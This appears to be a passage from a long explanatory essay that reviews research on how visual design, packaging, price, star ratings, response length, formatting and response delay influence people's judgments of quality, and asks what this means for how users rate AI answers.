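The effect also varies widely between studies. The meta-analysis estimated that true effects differ with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is larger than the average effect of 0.12. If they follow a bell curve, attractive design would make performance worse in roughly a quarter of cases. The researchers tested the type of device, the task, the users' goals and the way designers changed the interface, but none of these reliably explained the variation. They also found slight signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make the 0.12 average a little too high.

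### Counting only differences that users noticed

A newer meta-analysis by Schlamann, Nestler and Thielsch covers 31 studies with 18,794 people. The University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026) reports a small to medium benefit, clearly stronger than in the 2019 analysis, and no evidence that attractive design generally harms performance. The university's account gives no exact figure or confidence interval. By the usual convention, "small to medium" would mean a g between 0.2 and 0.5. At that size, a user of the attractive version would outperform a user of the less attractive one between 56 and 64 times in 100.

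The new analysis included only studies in which users perceived a difference in beauty between the versions. The 2019 analysis had required only that people rate the designs for beauty. There is a good argument for the stricter rule. If users find two designs equally attractive, comparing them can't show how beauty affects performance, and including such studies would pull the average effect towards zero.

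But the rule also means that the average describes only what happens when users find the new design more attractive, which a company paying for a redesign can't be sure of in advance. The rule could also favour positive results. People who struggled with the online clothing shop rated it as less beautiful afterwards, so when researchers ask about beauty only after the tasks, a difference in performance can produce a difference in rated beauty and make the study more likely to qualify. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a separate group to rate the designs beforehand.

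Requiring a visible difference may also favour comparisons with very ugly designs. Thielsch, Haines and Flacke suggest that beauty may not improve performance, and that ugliness may instead make it worse by irritating people or reducing their motivation. To test whether beauty helps or ugliness harms, an experiment would need a plain version as well as an attractive one and an ugly one.

The evidence now favours a modest average benefit over no effect or general harm. The size of the benefit in any particular case remains uncertain, because results in the 2026 analysis still varied clearly between studies. That analysis is also not independent of the earlier one, since Thielsch worked on both and they probably share many experiments.

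### What carries over to AI answers

A well-presented AI answer may therefore deserve part of its higher rating, as when the checklist on the grant page keeps the student from forgetting a document. But the gain could be smaller than these experiments suggest, because the usual alternative to a designed page is a plain paragraph, which is dull but not garish.

The rating also has to come after the student has used the answer, just as the pupils filled in their questionnaire after using the phones. A quick vote between two AI answers comes too early to reflect that gain, except perhaps faster reading.

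Better performance is even weaker evidence that an answer is true. In the reading tasks, researchers marked a response correct if it matched the website or app, and they did not vary whether the information there was true. If the event agency's app had shown the wrong founding year, the most careful readers would have been the most likely to give that year, and they would have been marked correct. By the same measure, a student who accurately copied the wrong closing date from the grant page would have done well.

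The medical website is the closest of these cases to an AI answer, because people read a text and then used the information in it. The attractive design did not measurably improve their results, but it raised their opinion of the text. People rated the same content 4.76 out of 7 on the attractive site and 4.10 on the unattractive one. That score combined four statements, including one about trusting the information and one about enjoying reading the site, so we can't tell how much of the increase was trust.

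## Packaging and appearance as evidence of hidden quality

People who thought better of a medical text because it was on an attractive website may have been reasoning sensibly, since an organisation that designs its pages carefully may well check its facts carefully too. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how often attractive medical websites are accurate, which a reader can't learn by looking at one of them.

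Shoppers also have to judge quality they can't see when a package is shut. In 1972 the consumer researchers Jerry Olson and Jacob Jacoby described how buyers infer quality from cues, the features they can observe. A cue can be part of the product itself, such as a jam's colour, or separate from it, such as the price or brand name, which could change without changing the jam.

Appearance is a convenient cue because it is one of the first things a buyer notices. Mugge (2011), in *The Effect of a Business-like Personality on the Perceived Performance Quality*, notes that buyers use it, along with price, brand and the salesperson's advice, to judge qualities they can't check before paying, such as a car's reliability.

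People can infer specific qualities from a product's appearance. Mugge had a designer alter a picture of a CD player to make it either angular or curved, and showed each of 95 people one version. The angular version was rated more business-like, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.8 for the curved one. Across two studies and five kinds of product, people expected business-like products to perform better, as they might expect of a person in a suit. Beauty doesn't always raise expectations of performance. Mugge notes that many people admire a lemon squeezer by the designer Philippe Starck but expect it to work badly, while a large hairdryer seems powerful without being any prettier.

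### Cue validity and cue weight

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model is a standard way to analyse such judgments. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains that the model describes a judge who infers something unobserved from several imperfect cues, and that it distinguishes a cue's validity from its weight, which is how much the judge relies on it. Researchers measure validity by comparing the cue with the truth, and weight by comparing it with the judge's answers.

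How much a judge relies on a cue can differ greatly from how well that cue predicts the truth. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied the lens model to AI models judging whether reviews were truthful. After the later stages of training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no relation to the truth (a correlation of 0.03). They ignored the single cue that best predicted truthfulness, how often the reviewer used first-person pronouns.

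An equation shows how these mismatches affect accuracy. In its simplest form, which assumes that the judge picks up nothing useful beyond the measured cues, it is:

accuracy = G × R_e × R_s

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. R_e is how well the cues predict the truth when combined in the best way, R_s is how consistently the judge uses the cues, and G is how closely the judge's way of combining them matches the best way. With R_e at 0.6 and R_s at 0.8, a judge with a G of 0.9 has a correlation of 0.43. If G falls to 0.2, the correlation is only 0.10, even though the judge is just as consistent and has the same information.

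When people in an experiment give polished answers higher scores, the experiment measures only how much weight they put on polish. To find out whether they are making a mistake, researchers also need to know how often polished answers are right.

### Why polish can be informative

Economists can explain why an expensive-looking package might be a valid cue to quality even if it has nothing to do with what is inside. Milgrom and Roberts (1984), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, modelled a company that launches an experience good, which buyers can judge only by using it, and can spend money on advertising that contains no information. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008), in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*, summarise why such advertising can still signal quality. Companies with good products get more repeat sales, so each first-time buyer the advertising attracts is worth more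 to them.

The same reasoning applies to packaging. Suppose a handsome new package costs £60,000 and attracts 20,000 first-time buyers, and every sale earns £1. If the product is good, people buy it five times on average, so the package brings in £100,000, which more than covers its cost. If the product is bad, they buy it once, and the package brings in only £20,000. A company that knows its product is bad would lose £40,000 by copying the package, so buyers can reasonably take the package as a sign of quality.

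This holds only if polish is expensive and buyers find out when a product is bad and stop buying it. If the package cost only £10,000, the bad producer would make a profit on it too. With a credence quality, buyers may never find out, so the bad producer also gets repeat sales and has just as much reason to pay for the package.

### What happens when polish becomes cheap

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a drop in the cost of polish can matter. Suppose half of all products are good, and that 80% of good products and 30% of bad ones look polished. The probability that a polished product is good is then:

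(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

If polish becomes so easy to add that 75% of bad products have it, the probability that a polished product is good falls to 0.52, barely above the 0.50 a buyer could assume without looking. The table shows the results for 100 good products and 100 bad ones.

| Appearance | Good products | Bad products | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, while polish is expensive | 80 | 30 | 73% |
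| Plain, while polish is expensive | 20 | 70 | 22% |
| Polished, once polish is cheap | 80 | 75 | 52% |
| Plain, once polish is cheap | 20 | 25 | 44% |

Polish became a worse cue only because more of the bad products acquired it, while the good products stayed as polished as before. A buyer who still trusts polish as much as before will expect to be right 73% of the time but will be right 52% of the time. The buyer will also be too suspicious of plain products, which are now good twice as often as they used to be.

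An AI assistant can lay out a wrong answer as neatly as a right one, with almost no extra work. The student with the grant page may have learned from books and official leaflets that a clear checklist usually comes from someone who knew the subject and took time over it. For an assistant's answers, the proportions may be closer to 80% and 75% than to 80% and 30%, in which case the checklist is almost no evidence that the closing date is right. The proportions will vary with the assistant and the topic.

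Researchers have already measured this kind of change in writing produced with AI. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for jobs with a short proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before AI writing tools were common, employers favoured proposals tailored to the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favour these proposals, because tailoring took effort and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. After AI tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

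Employers responded by relying less on tailored cover letters. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications on the same site around April 2023, when it introduced a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Experienced employers changed more than inexperienced ones, and employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores from past jobs. This is encouraging because it shows that people can give a cue less weight when it becomes less reliable. But these employers could see whether the people they hired did the work, while someone who asks an assistant about tenancy law may never find out whether the answer was right.

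In scientific writing, the link between complex prose and quality seems to have reversed for papers written with AI help. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, scored papers posted online before formal review for complexity of writing, based on word and sentence length, and checked whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among those that seemed to have had AI help. Reviewers' scores for more than 7,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

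The study can't show that AI made any paper worse, because its method for detecting AI help was imperfect and authors with weaker papers may have been more inclined to use AI. But the cause hardly matters to a reviewer who wants to know whether impressive prose is a good sign.

### When looks conflict with stated performance

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Hoegg et al., 2010) found in the first of three experiments that when a product's looks conflicted with the stated performance of one of its features, people's judgments of that feature shifted in favour of the unattractive product. This is the opposite of what we might expect, which is that the more attractive product would benefit.

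According to the researchers, people expect an attractive product to perform better, so they are surprised to read that the ugly one does. They then think harder about the feature and give it more credit than they would have without the pictures. An attractive design can therefore count against a product, the reverse of its usual effect, if the reader has clear evidence that the product performs worse.

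In experiments published in 2011, JoAndrea Hoegg and Joseph Alba used pictures of products that people found equally attractive but that differed in how well they looked as if they would work. Participants read expert reviews of two products, one review always more favourable than the other, and the researchers told them to judge by the reviews alone. Some participants also saw the pictures. Hoegg (2015), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, reports that when a shoe with the worse review looked as if it would perform better, people's judgments shifted in its favour. The pictures narrowed the gap, but people still judged the shoe with the better review to be better. When the shoe that looked as if it would perform better also had the better review, the pictures made no difference.

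With cookware, speakers, in-line skates and electric mixers, the pictures changed ratings only for the feature that looked better or worse. A halo effect should have changed ratings of the other features too, so participants seem more likely to have inferred quality from a specific cue. The pictures had an effect only when participants knew beforehand which feature they would judge. Those who saw the pictures before learning this rated the feature no differently from people who saw no pictures.

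### Guessing a quality that nobody has stated

The reviews in those experiments described the feature that people had to judge, but buyers more often have to guess about something the description leaves out. *The Influence of Product Aesthetics on Consumer Inference Making* (Crolic, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports five studies of such guesses. In most of the studies, the guesses favored the attractive product.

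In one study, 227 students compared two imaginary smartphones. One was better on two stated features, such as memory and processor speed, and the students had to estimate a missing figure, such as the camera's resolution. For some students, the weaker phone had either a faster connection or a much more attractive design. 34.5% of students guessed that the weaker phone also had the better missing figure when its advantage was the connection, compared with 56.9% when its advantage was the design. Connection speed should have been the more useful cue, because it has at least some relation to the quality of a phone's other electronics.

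In the second study, the researchers set up a table at the University of Oxford with two Bosch kettles, having removed the bases that showed how many temperature settings each had. One kettle was labelled as boiling water faster and keeping it hot for longer, but the other was better-looking. To give people a reason to be accurate, the researchers told them that correctly guessing which kettle had more settings would enter them in a draw for a £50 gift card. When the researchers showed plain sketches instead of the kettles, 58% of people chose the kettle with the better label, compared with only 29% when they showed the real kettles.

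With 74 participants, this is a large difference, but the comparison was not properly randomised. The researchers used the sketches on the first day and the kettles on the next two, so the two groups may have differed. The real kettles may also have shown participants more than their beauty, such as how solid they seemed.

If people prefer attractive products because they reason that a company with good designers probably has good engineers, hearing that a product is attractive should work nearly as well as seeing it. Crolic and colleagues tested this in their third study by asking people to estimate the maximum safe temperature of two sets of cookware. Some saw pictures, while others read only that the sets had scored 7.9 and 6.2 out of 10 for appearance. When the more attractive set had worse features, people who read the scores still estimated that the other set could stand 95°F more heat,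 while people who saw the pictures put the difference at only 32°F. Crolic and colleagues conclude that a conscious belief about design and quality cannot fully explain the effect. But a 1.7-point difference may seem smaller when read as scores than when seen in pictures, and the researchers excluded about a quarter of the participants, nearly all because they disagreed about which set was more attractive.

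The fourth study tested whether a reminder about the companies would help. Participants judged the wireless connections of two laptops, one faster and one more attractive. Some learned that the faster one came from "Ultimate Engineering" and the attractive one from "Dream Design". The figures below show how much higher participants rated the faster laptop's connection than the other's on a ten-point scale.

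| | No pictures | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No company names | +0.94 | −1.03 |
| Company names | +1.80 | +0.36 |

With the names, the faster laptop again scored higher, and Crolic and colleagues say that the names reduced the bias. But the pictures lowered the faster laptop's score by 1.97 points without the names and 1.44 points with them, and the difference between those drops was not significant. The names seem to have given people a separate reason to favour the faster laptop, without clearly making them less susceptible to looks. Adding a warning to an assistant's polished answer might similarly lower users' overall trust without reducing the credit they give for polish.

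In the last study, both laptops cost $799. Shoppers often reason that if two products cost the same and one has a faster processor, the other must be better at something else. People who saw no pictures reasoned this way about memory. Those who saw that the faster laptop was also more attractive did not. They expected it to have about 2 GB more memory than the other, whether or not they knew the prices.

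Looks lose their influence when there is enough other evidence. In another smartphone experiment, the picture affected estimates when the less attractive phone was better on two stated features, but not when it was better on three.

Crolic and colleagues describe these inferences as biased. They checked beforehand that nobody could read the missing figure off the pictures, but they did not survey the market to see whether looks are a valid cue. If better-looking kettles usually do have more temperature settings, choosing the attractive one was a good guess. The studies do show that people give looks more weight than other information that seems at least as relevant.

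Together with the 2010 experiments, they also suggest that attractive design is most likely to mislead people when they have to guess how well a product performs. Good looks tend to help the product then, but can hurt it if people can read that it performs worse. Readers of an AI answer usually have to guess whether it is accurate, since the answer rarely comes with an independent review of its facts.

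### Tall containers and half-empty boxes

The shape of a package can also affect how much people think it holds. In the best-known work on this, *Vital dimensions in volume perception*, Raghubir and Krishna (1999) found that people think a tall, thin cylinder holds more than a short, wide one of the same volume. Height is a reasonable cue among bottles of similar width, but people seem to use it even when widths differ. With boxes, however, Kim, Song and Sohn found in two studies, reported in *Reversed Elongation Effect on Boxes*, that short, wide ones seem larger. Mugge cites other research in which packages that attracted more attention also seemed to hold more.

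US food regulations limit "slack fill", the difference between a container's capacity and the volume of food inside it. They class a container as misleading if buyers can't see into it and it has empty space that serves no purpose. They accept space that protects the food, space that the packing machinery needs, and space that appears when the contents settle. A bag of crisps can therefore contain a lot of air, because the air keeps the crisps from breaking, but a manufacturer can't use an oversized box just to make a portion look bigger.

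The rules let companies make the box as attractive as they like. They apply even though the label must also state how much food the package contains, so regulators evidently did not think a correct number in small print would always correct a false impression. A similar rule for AI answers would allow headings and colours but forbid, for instance, a "verified" badge on facts that nobody had verified.

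### Star ratings as a cue

Buyers who distrust packaging can look at other customers' ratings, but an average star rating is also only a cue to quality. In *Navigating by the stars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) measured how well these ratings reflect quality and how much buyers rely on them. They compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms, with scores from *Consumer Reports* laboratory tests. According to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*, a product with a higher average rating than another had a 57% chance of also having tested better, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Under the usual assumption that both scores follow bell curves, 57% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2.

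Part of the problem was that many averages came from too few ratings. Customers also rated expensive products and premium brands higher than other products with the same test score. Price and reputation could have inflated ratings for products that performed no better. Alternatively, the expensive products may have been better in ways the magazine did not test, or a high price may have changed how people experienced the product.

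Shoppers nevertheless relied on the average rating more than on price or the number of ratings, and they trusted an average from a handful of customers about as much as one from many. De Langhe and colleagues call this an "illusion of validity".

The consumer researcher Itamar Simonson replied in *Imperfect Progress* that De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein had overstated their conclusions. He argued that reviews often greatly help people estimate quality, and that only a small minority of shoppers consult *Consumer Reports*. He also questioned whether objective performance is what matters to buyers. In their response, *Star wars* (2016), the three researchers insisted that it is.

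Both sides have a point, depending on the product. If a customer loves headphones that tested badly, it would be odd to call their five-star rating wrong. But most people who rate a smoke alarm have never had a fire. Whether it would warn them of one is, for them, a credence quality, and they can rate little except the alarm's looks, its price and how easy it was to install. An answer to a factual question is more like the smoke alarm.

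*Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not* (Meister and Reinholtz, 2022) describes a further weakness of star ratings. People rate a product against what they expected of it, so four stars for a cheap kettle and four stars for an expensive one don't mean the same thing. Side-by-side votes on AI answers largely avoid this problem, since the voter judges both answers against the same request.

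Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, also found a weak link between ratings and test results, using tests by the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest instead of *Consumer Reports*. According to TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?*, they matched 1,322 electronic products in 224 categories with their Amazon ratings, and the test winner also had the best customer rating in only 69 categories (31%). The average category had about six products, so a random pick would have found the winner about one time in six, which means the ratings did carry some information. The link was weaker for products that had been on sale longer and disappeared among older products.

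The researchers also found that the higher a product's average rating, the less its tested quality affected sales. This pattern resembles masking, with a high rating rather than good presentation hiding poor quality. However, the evidence comes from ordinary sales, not an experiment, so something else about highly rated products may be responsible.

### What people reward in AI answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the lens model to study ratings of AI answers in PRISM, a public collection from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities were to them, including being factual, helpful, safe and well written. They then put questions to several AI models at once and scored each answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

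To find out what earned an answer high scores, the researchers measured 12 features of its text. Seven were meant to stand for the seven qualities. For example, they measured helpfulness by how close the answer was in meaning to the request, and factual content by how many numbers and capitalised words it had. The other five, which the survey had not asked about, included length, lists and headings, and phrases refusing to answer. The researchers compared answers to the same request and controlled for which model wrote each one.

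Length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the request was associated with an increase of 3.7 points, coherence with 1.6, and lists and headings with 1.9. Phrases of refusal were associated with a decrease of 2.1 points. The model and the order of the answers alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores between answers to the same request. Adding the seven measures of what people said they wanted raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%.

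Participants may have used length and layout as cues to the qualities they cared about, without thinking of themselves as rewarding length. After each conversation, they rated how factual and informative their preferred answer was, and they tended to rate longer answers higher. This association was small, but the measure designed to capture factual content had almost no association with the ratings. Answers with more lists and headings also seemed more helpful to participants.

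Participants did have some insight into their own preferences. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. People who said a particular quality was important to them also gave higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on it.

These results show that people rewarded length and formatting, but this association doesn't show that they were wrong to do so. Length may be a cue like the height of a container, since longer answers usually contain more information, though not always. The typical answer in PRISM was only 57 words long because the data collectors had capped the length, and an extra sentence may well have been useful in an answer that short. Today's assistants can write much longer answers with far more formatting, so how much people rely on these cues, and how well the cues indicate quality, may have changed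 since 2023.

The comparison with the qualities people said they wanted is also less damning than it first appears, because the researchers had only rough measures of those qualities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measures barely matched what participants perceived. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were true, so an answer with the wrong closing date for the grant would have had the same score for factual content as one with the right date.

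## When presentation changes the experience itself

A shopper who expects the better-looking kettle to have more temperature settings can check that guess by counting the settings. But when someone enjoys a wine more because of the price on the bottle, the wine may really taste better to them. If it does, they aren't wrong about the taste, though they may be wrong about what caused it.

It's hard to tell these cases apart, because a person who says an expensive wine tastes better might be enjoying it more or might be reasoning that expensive wine must be good. Leonard Lee, Shane Frederick and Dan Ariely separated the two by varying when drinkers learned that a beer contained vinegar. Live Science's *Good Beer Not Just a Matter of Taste* reports that 388 pub patrons tried an ordinary beer and "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Some learned about the vinegar before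 tasting, some afterwards, and some never did.

Learning beforehand that a beer contains vinegar can change how it tastes. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) summarises an experiment in which people who were told about the vinegar before tasting gave significantly lower ratings than people who were told after tasting but before rating. Both groups could reason that vinegar must spoil beer, but only the first heard early enough for the news to affect the taste. Drinkers who didn't know in advance preferred the beer with vinegar, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*. Those who did know may simply have searched for a sour note, but that would still change how the beer tasted to them.

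### Beer labels and burger wrappers

Most experiments on labels lack this check on timing. In 1964, Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl sent a few hundred volunteers five popular lagers and compared their ratings with and without labels (described in Money, 2014). The volunteers generally couldn't tell the unlabelled beers apart, but labels influenced their ratings. If people can't taste a difference between two beers, any difference in their ratings of the labelled bottles must come from the labels.

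Uhl later questioned the first half of this result. He and Gary Mauser argued in *Allison and Uhl Revisited* (1979) that rating beers one at a time was too crude a test. They had 240 students compare pairs drawn from nine brands, first without brand names and then with them. The names changed judgments of how strong, light, heavy-bodied and filling the beers were, but had no significant effect on judgments of bitterness, aftertaste, carbonation or smoothness, or on which beer the students preferred. This is only weak evidence that brands don't affect enjoyment, because the unlabelled beers always came first and the effect on preference came close to the study's strict threshold for significance.

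Some later results match those of the 1964 study. Brauwelt reports that 138 tasters in Oregon could not distinguish Budvar, Heineken and Stella Artois. The young drinkers in *Probably not the best lager in the world* could not pick out their favourite lager in a blind tasting, but they changed their ratings when they saw the bottles. These tests used similar lagers, whereas Uhl and Mauser included light lagers and ales. Labels probably matter most when the products are otherwise hard to tell apart.

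In *Effects of fast food branding on young children's taste preferences*, Robinson, Borzekowski and colleagues (2007) had 63 preschool children, aged three and a half to five, taste five pairs of identical foods and drinks. One item in each pair came in McDonald's packaging and the other in matching packaging without the brand. The children said whether the two tasted the same or one tasted better, and they tended to prefer the one in the McDonald's packaging. But Elliott (2014), who had reassessed the finding with colleagues, suggested that for children this young the wrapping may matter more than the brand on it.

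A four-year-old who says the branded chips taste better may also mean that the wrapper is nicer. In *Food packaging cues influence taste perception and increase effort provision*, Enax, Weber and colleagues (2015) had 179 schoolchildren rate three identical yogurt snacks in different packaging. The packaging also affected how hard the children would work for a snack, which shows that it changed how much they wanted the snack, though not necessarily how it tasted to them.

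The systematic review *Impact of food, beverage, and alcohol brand marketing on consumptive behaviors* found that children generally prefer branded foods, but it found mixed results for how much they eat. In one experiment, branded packaging led girls, but not boys, to eat more, while a similar experiment found no overall effect. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all of these studies.

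### The same wine at two prices

The best-known experiment on price is Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*. Twenty volunteers in a brain scanner tasted what they believed were five wines, costing $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle. There were only three wines, two of which were served twice at different prices, according to Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*. The volunteers liked one wine, which actually cost $90, much more when they thought it cost $90 than when they thought it cost $10. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that researchers associate with pleasure, was also more active at the higher price. When the volunteers later tasted the wines without prices, they liked the cheapest best.

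Two of the researchers drew different conclusions. Baba Shiv told Stanford News (2008) that price was changing people's experience of the product. Antonio Rangel told Caltech that, strictly speaking, the only firm finding was the extra brain activity, although he found it hard to believe that the experience was unaffected. His caution seems right, because brain regions that respond to pleasure also respond to the expectation of it.

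Later experiments confirm that price can affect ratings, but they disagree about whether high prices help or low prices hurt.

Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the scanner experiment with 30 people. Wines averaged 5.0 for pleasantness without a price, 5.2 when labelled €18 and 4.2 when labelled €3. Almost the whole effect therefore came from the low price making the wines less pleasant. However, the tasting without prices took place a week later. The study was also not an independent replication, because Hilke Plassmann worked on both studies.

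*Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) found the reverse among 140 visitors to a public event at the University of Basel. A 10-franc wine scored 2.5 out of 6 for pleasantness at its true price and 3.0 when labelled 40 francs. Labelling a 65-franc wine as costing 16 francs made no significant difference. The increase for the cheap wine only just reached significance, and the researchers did not correct for having run many tests. Prices did not affect intensity ratings, so drinkers were not just scoring everything higher when the price was high.

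*Half-Blind Tasting* (Goldstein, 2020) used real prices. Fifty-three people at Berkeley tasted the same wine from two bottles, one with its label and price showing and the other in a paper bag, and chose the one they liked better. Only 26% chose the visible bottle when it cost $5, compared with 59% when it cost $50. The preference for the $50 bottle could easily be chance, because that group had only 18 people, but they did say they would pay $4.78 more for it than for the wine in the bag.

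The table includes a fourth experiment, in which Almenberg and Dreber (2011) told people the price of a wine either before or after they tasted it.

| Experiment | Did a high price raise enjoyment? | Did a low price reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Hardly | Yes |
| Werner and colleagues | Yes | Not clearly |
| Goldstein | Not clearly | Yes |
| Almenberg and Dreber | Yes, among women | No |

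What people usually pay may explain some of this. The Berkeley drinkers typically spent about $15 on a bottle, so $5 would have seemed low to them, whereas 16 francs may have seemed ordinary in Basel. But none of these experiments included enough prices to test this explanation.

Any enjoyment that a high price adds doesn't seem to come from the wine itself. Goldstein and colleagues analysed 6,175 ratings that 506 people gave to 523 wines without knowing the prices. Among people with no wine training, a wine that cost ten times as much scored about four points lower on a 100-point scale. The 12% with training seemed to like expensive wines more, by about seven points, but that estimate is uncertain. About four-fifths of the ratings were for wines costing between $6 and $15, so the study provides less evidence about very expensive bottles.

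### A discounted drink and fewer solved puzzles

Enjoyment is easy to misreport, so an effect on performance would be more convincing. Shiv, Ziv Carmon and Ariely looked for one in 2005 with an energy drink that was supposed to sharpen the mind. People who bought it at a discount solved fewer puzzles than people who paid full price for the same drink. Favourable advertising also affected how many they solved.

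The researchers argue that people expected less from a cheap drink, and that this expectation impaired their performance without their realising it. Rao (2005), in *The Quality of Price as a Quality Cue*, notes that the effect disappeared when the researchers subtly drew people's attention to the link between price and quality. Rao adds that the experiments did not establish how expectations change performance, and that low expectations might lead people to try harder if money were at stake.

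Cornil et al. (2017) cite other studies in which the labels and logos of energy drinks affected people's reflexes and their driving in a video game. These studies make the general idea more plausible, but they don't repeat the discount experiment, so its central result still needs a direct replication.

### Is the extra enjoyment worth paying for?

Suppose someone enjoys a wine more because it has a $90 price tag. One view is that the extra pleasure has real value, because the drinker wanted an enjoyable evening and had one. On this view, pleasure caused by the price tag counts too, so a higher enjoyment score would reflect a benefit of presentation.

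But the buyer may have been paying for something else, such as a wine that would impress a guest with a trained palate or taste better even from an unmarked bottle. The added pleasure can also be worth less than its price. Guests may enjoy a $10 wine more when their host tells them it cost $90, and they pay nothing for it. But if a shop sells them the same wine for $90, they pay $80 extra to believe they are drinking a better one.

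It is harder to tell whether the effect depends on a false belief. The price doesn't have to be false, since Almenberg and Dreber found that a real high price raised women's ratings. But those women may still have believed that they would like a more expensive wine more, and blind tastings suggest that most people don't. In Goldstein's experiment, the prices were true, but people wrongly assumed that the two bottles held different wines. If buyers would lose the pleasure once they understood its source, the seller has a reason to keep them ignorant. Rao worries about this kind of exploitation, and also that companies may work less on improving their products if they can raise expectations instead.

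Enjoyment is usually enough to judge a wine a success, provided the buyer didn't overpay. Medicine is harder to judge because it can aim both to relieve symptoms and to treat their cause. If an impressive box makes a painkiller work better, the patient gets the relief they wanted. But an antibiotic has to kill bacteria, and the box can't help it do that. If the antibiotic fails, the box may still make the patient feel better for a few days and put off going back to the doctor. The packaging has then done harm by making it harder to notice that the treatment failed.

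Rao makes a similar point with a lawnmower. If a mower can't cut grass, its owner's expectations won't change that, although they might make up for a small difference between two mowers that both work. How much expectations can help depends on whether the buyer wants an experience or a result outside it.

### Does a slower answer seem more thoughtful?

The wait before an answer can also affect how people judge the answer. In 2011 Ryan Buell and Michael Norton studied simulated online services, including a travel website that showed waiting visitors which airlines it was searching. People valued the service more when they could see this work, and sometimes preferred a wait to instant results, even though the results were the same. Buell and Norton called this the labour illusion.

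Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of waiting for an AI assistant in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They randomly assigned 240 American adults to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each response, while the screen showed only a pulsing cursor and no sign of the assistant's work. Each person did three tasks, which involved either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, such as to a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home.

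People rated the responses 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The gain was about a third of the typical spread between people's scores. They rated usefulness 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, but 20 seconds brought no significant gain. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust.

All the responses came from GPT-4o, but people wrote their own prompts and could ask as many questions as they liked, so they read different answers. Random assignment should make the answers similar on average, and people in the three groups sent similar numbers of prompts. However, the researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% over the intended time. A slow connection is much more likely to add 0.4 seconds to a 2-second wait than 4 seconds to a 20-second wait, so this rule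 may have removed more people from the 2-second group and made the groups less comparable. A cleaner test would give everyone the same text after different waits. Tan and colleagues cite research on image generators that came closer to this and found that people sometimes rated identical images higher after a longer wait.

Most of the effect on thoughtfulness seems to come from what people inferred from the delay, not from a change in their experience. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking or processing. Only five, all in the 9-second groups, said they had used the time productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning their next question. The pause may have helped them, but the study did not report whether anyone's finished work was better.

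A delay can be a valid cue, because some models spend longer on a problem to get a more accurate answer. But users can't check whether a pause involved any extra work. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow some responses, but warn that this can be deceptive and recommend telling users about the delay or letting them control it.

### Which AI answers are like wine?

As with wine, if a parent and child enjoy a bedtime story more because of its illustrations or how it looks on the page, the story has served its purpose better and deserves a higher rating for enjoyment. The same is true of a chat about football or a word game. The extra enjoyment doesn't depend on a false belief, since people can know exactly why an illustrated story is more fun.

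Facts and code are like the antibiotic, because presentation doesn't change whether they are correct. A faulty program will crash even if the explanation beside it is elegant, and a funder's closing date doesn't depend on how confident an applicant feels. Good presentation can still help people understand or use an answer, but it can't make up for a wrong one. Low expectations may even be useful. Rao suggests that someone who expects a cheap used car to perform badly may drive it more carefully. Similarly, a user who doubts a plain-looking answer may check it.

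Advice is usually like medicine too, though part of it is like the painkiller. Someone who is anxious about a dispute with a landlord may want reassurance as well as an accurate account of the law, and a warm, well-organised answer can comfort them even if it gets the law wrong. That comfort is a benefit while it lasts, but it can also keep them from calling a lawyer.

The type of task doesn't always determine whether a user's enjoyment is a good measure of an answer's success. A slogan looks like creative work, but it has to appeal to customers, so the enjoyment of the person who asked for it is a poor measure. Enjoyment is usually reason enough for a conversation, but not if the user has chest pain and is deciding whether to go to hospital.

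## Why answers that read easily seem more accurate

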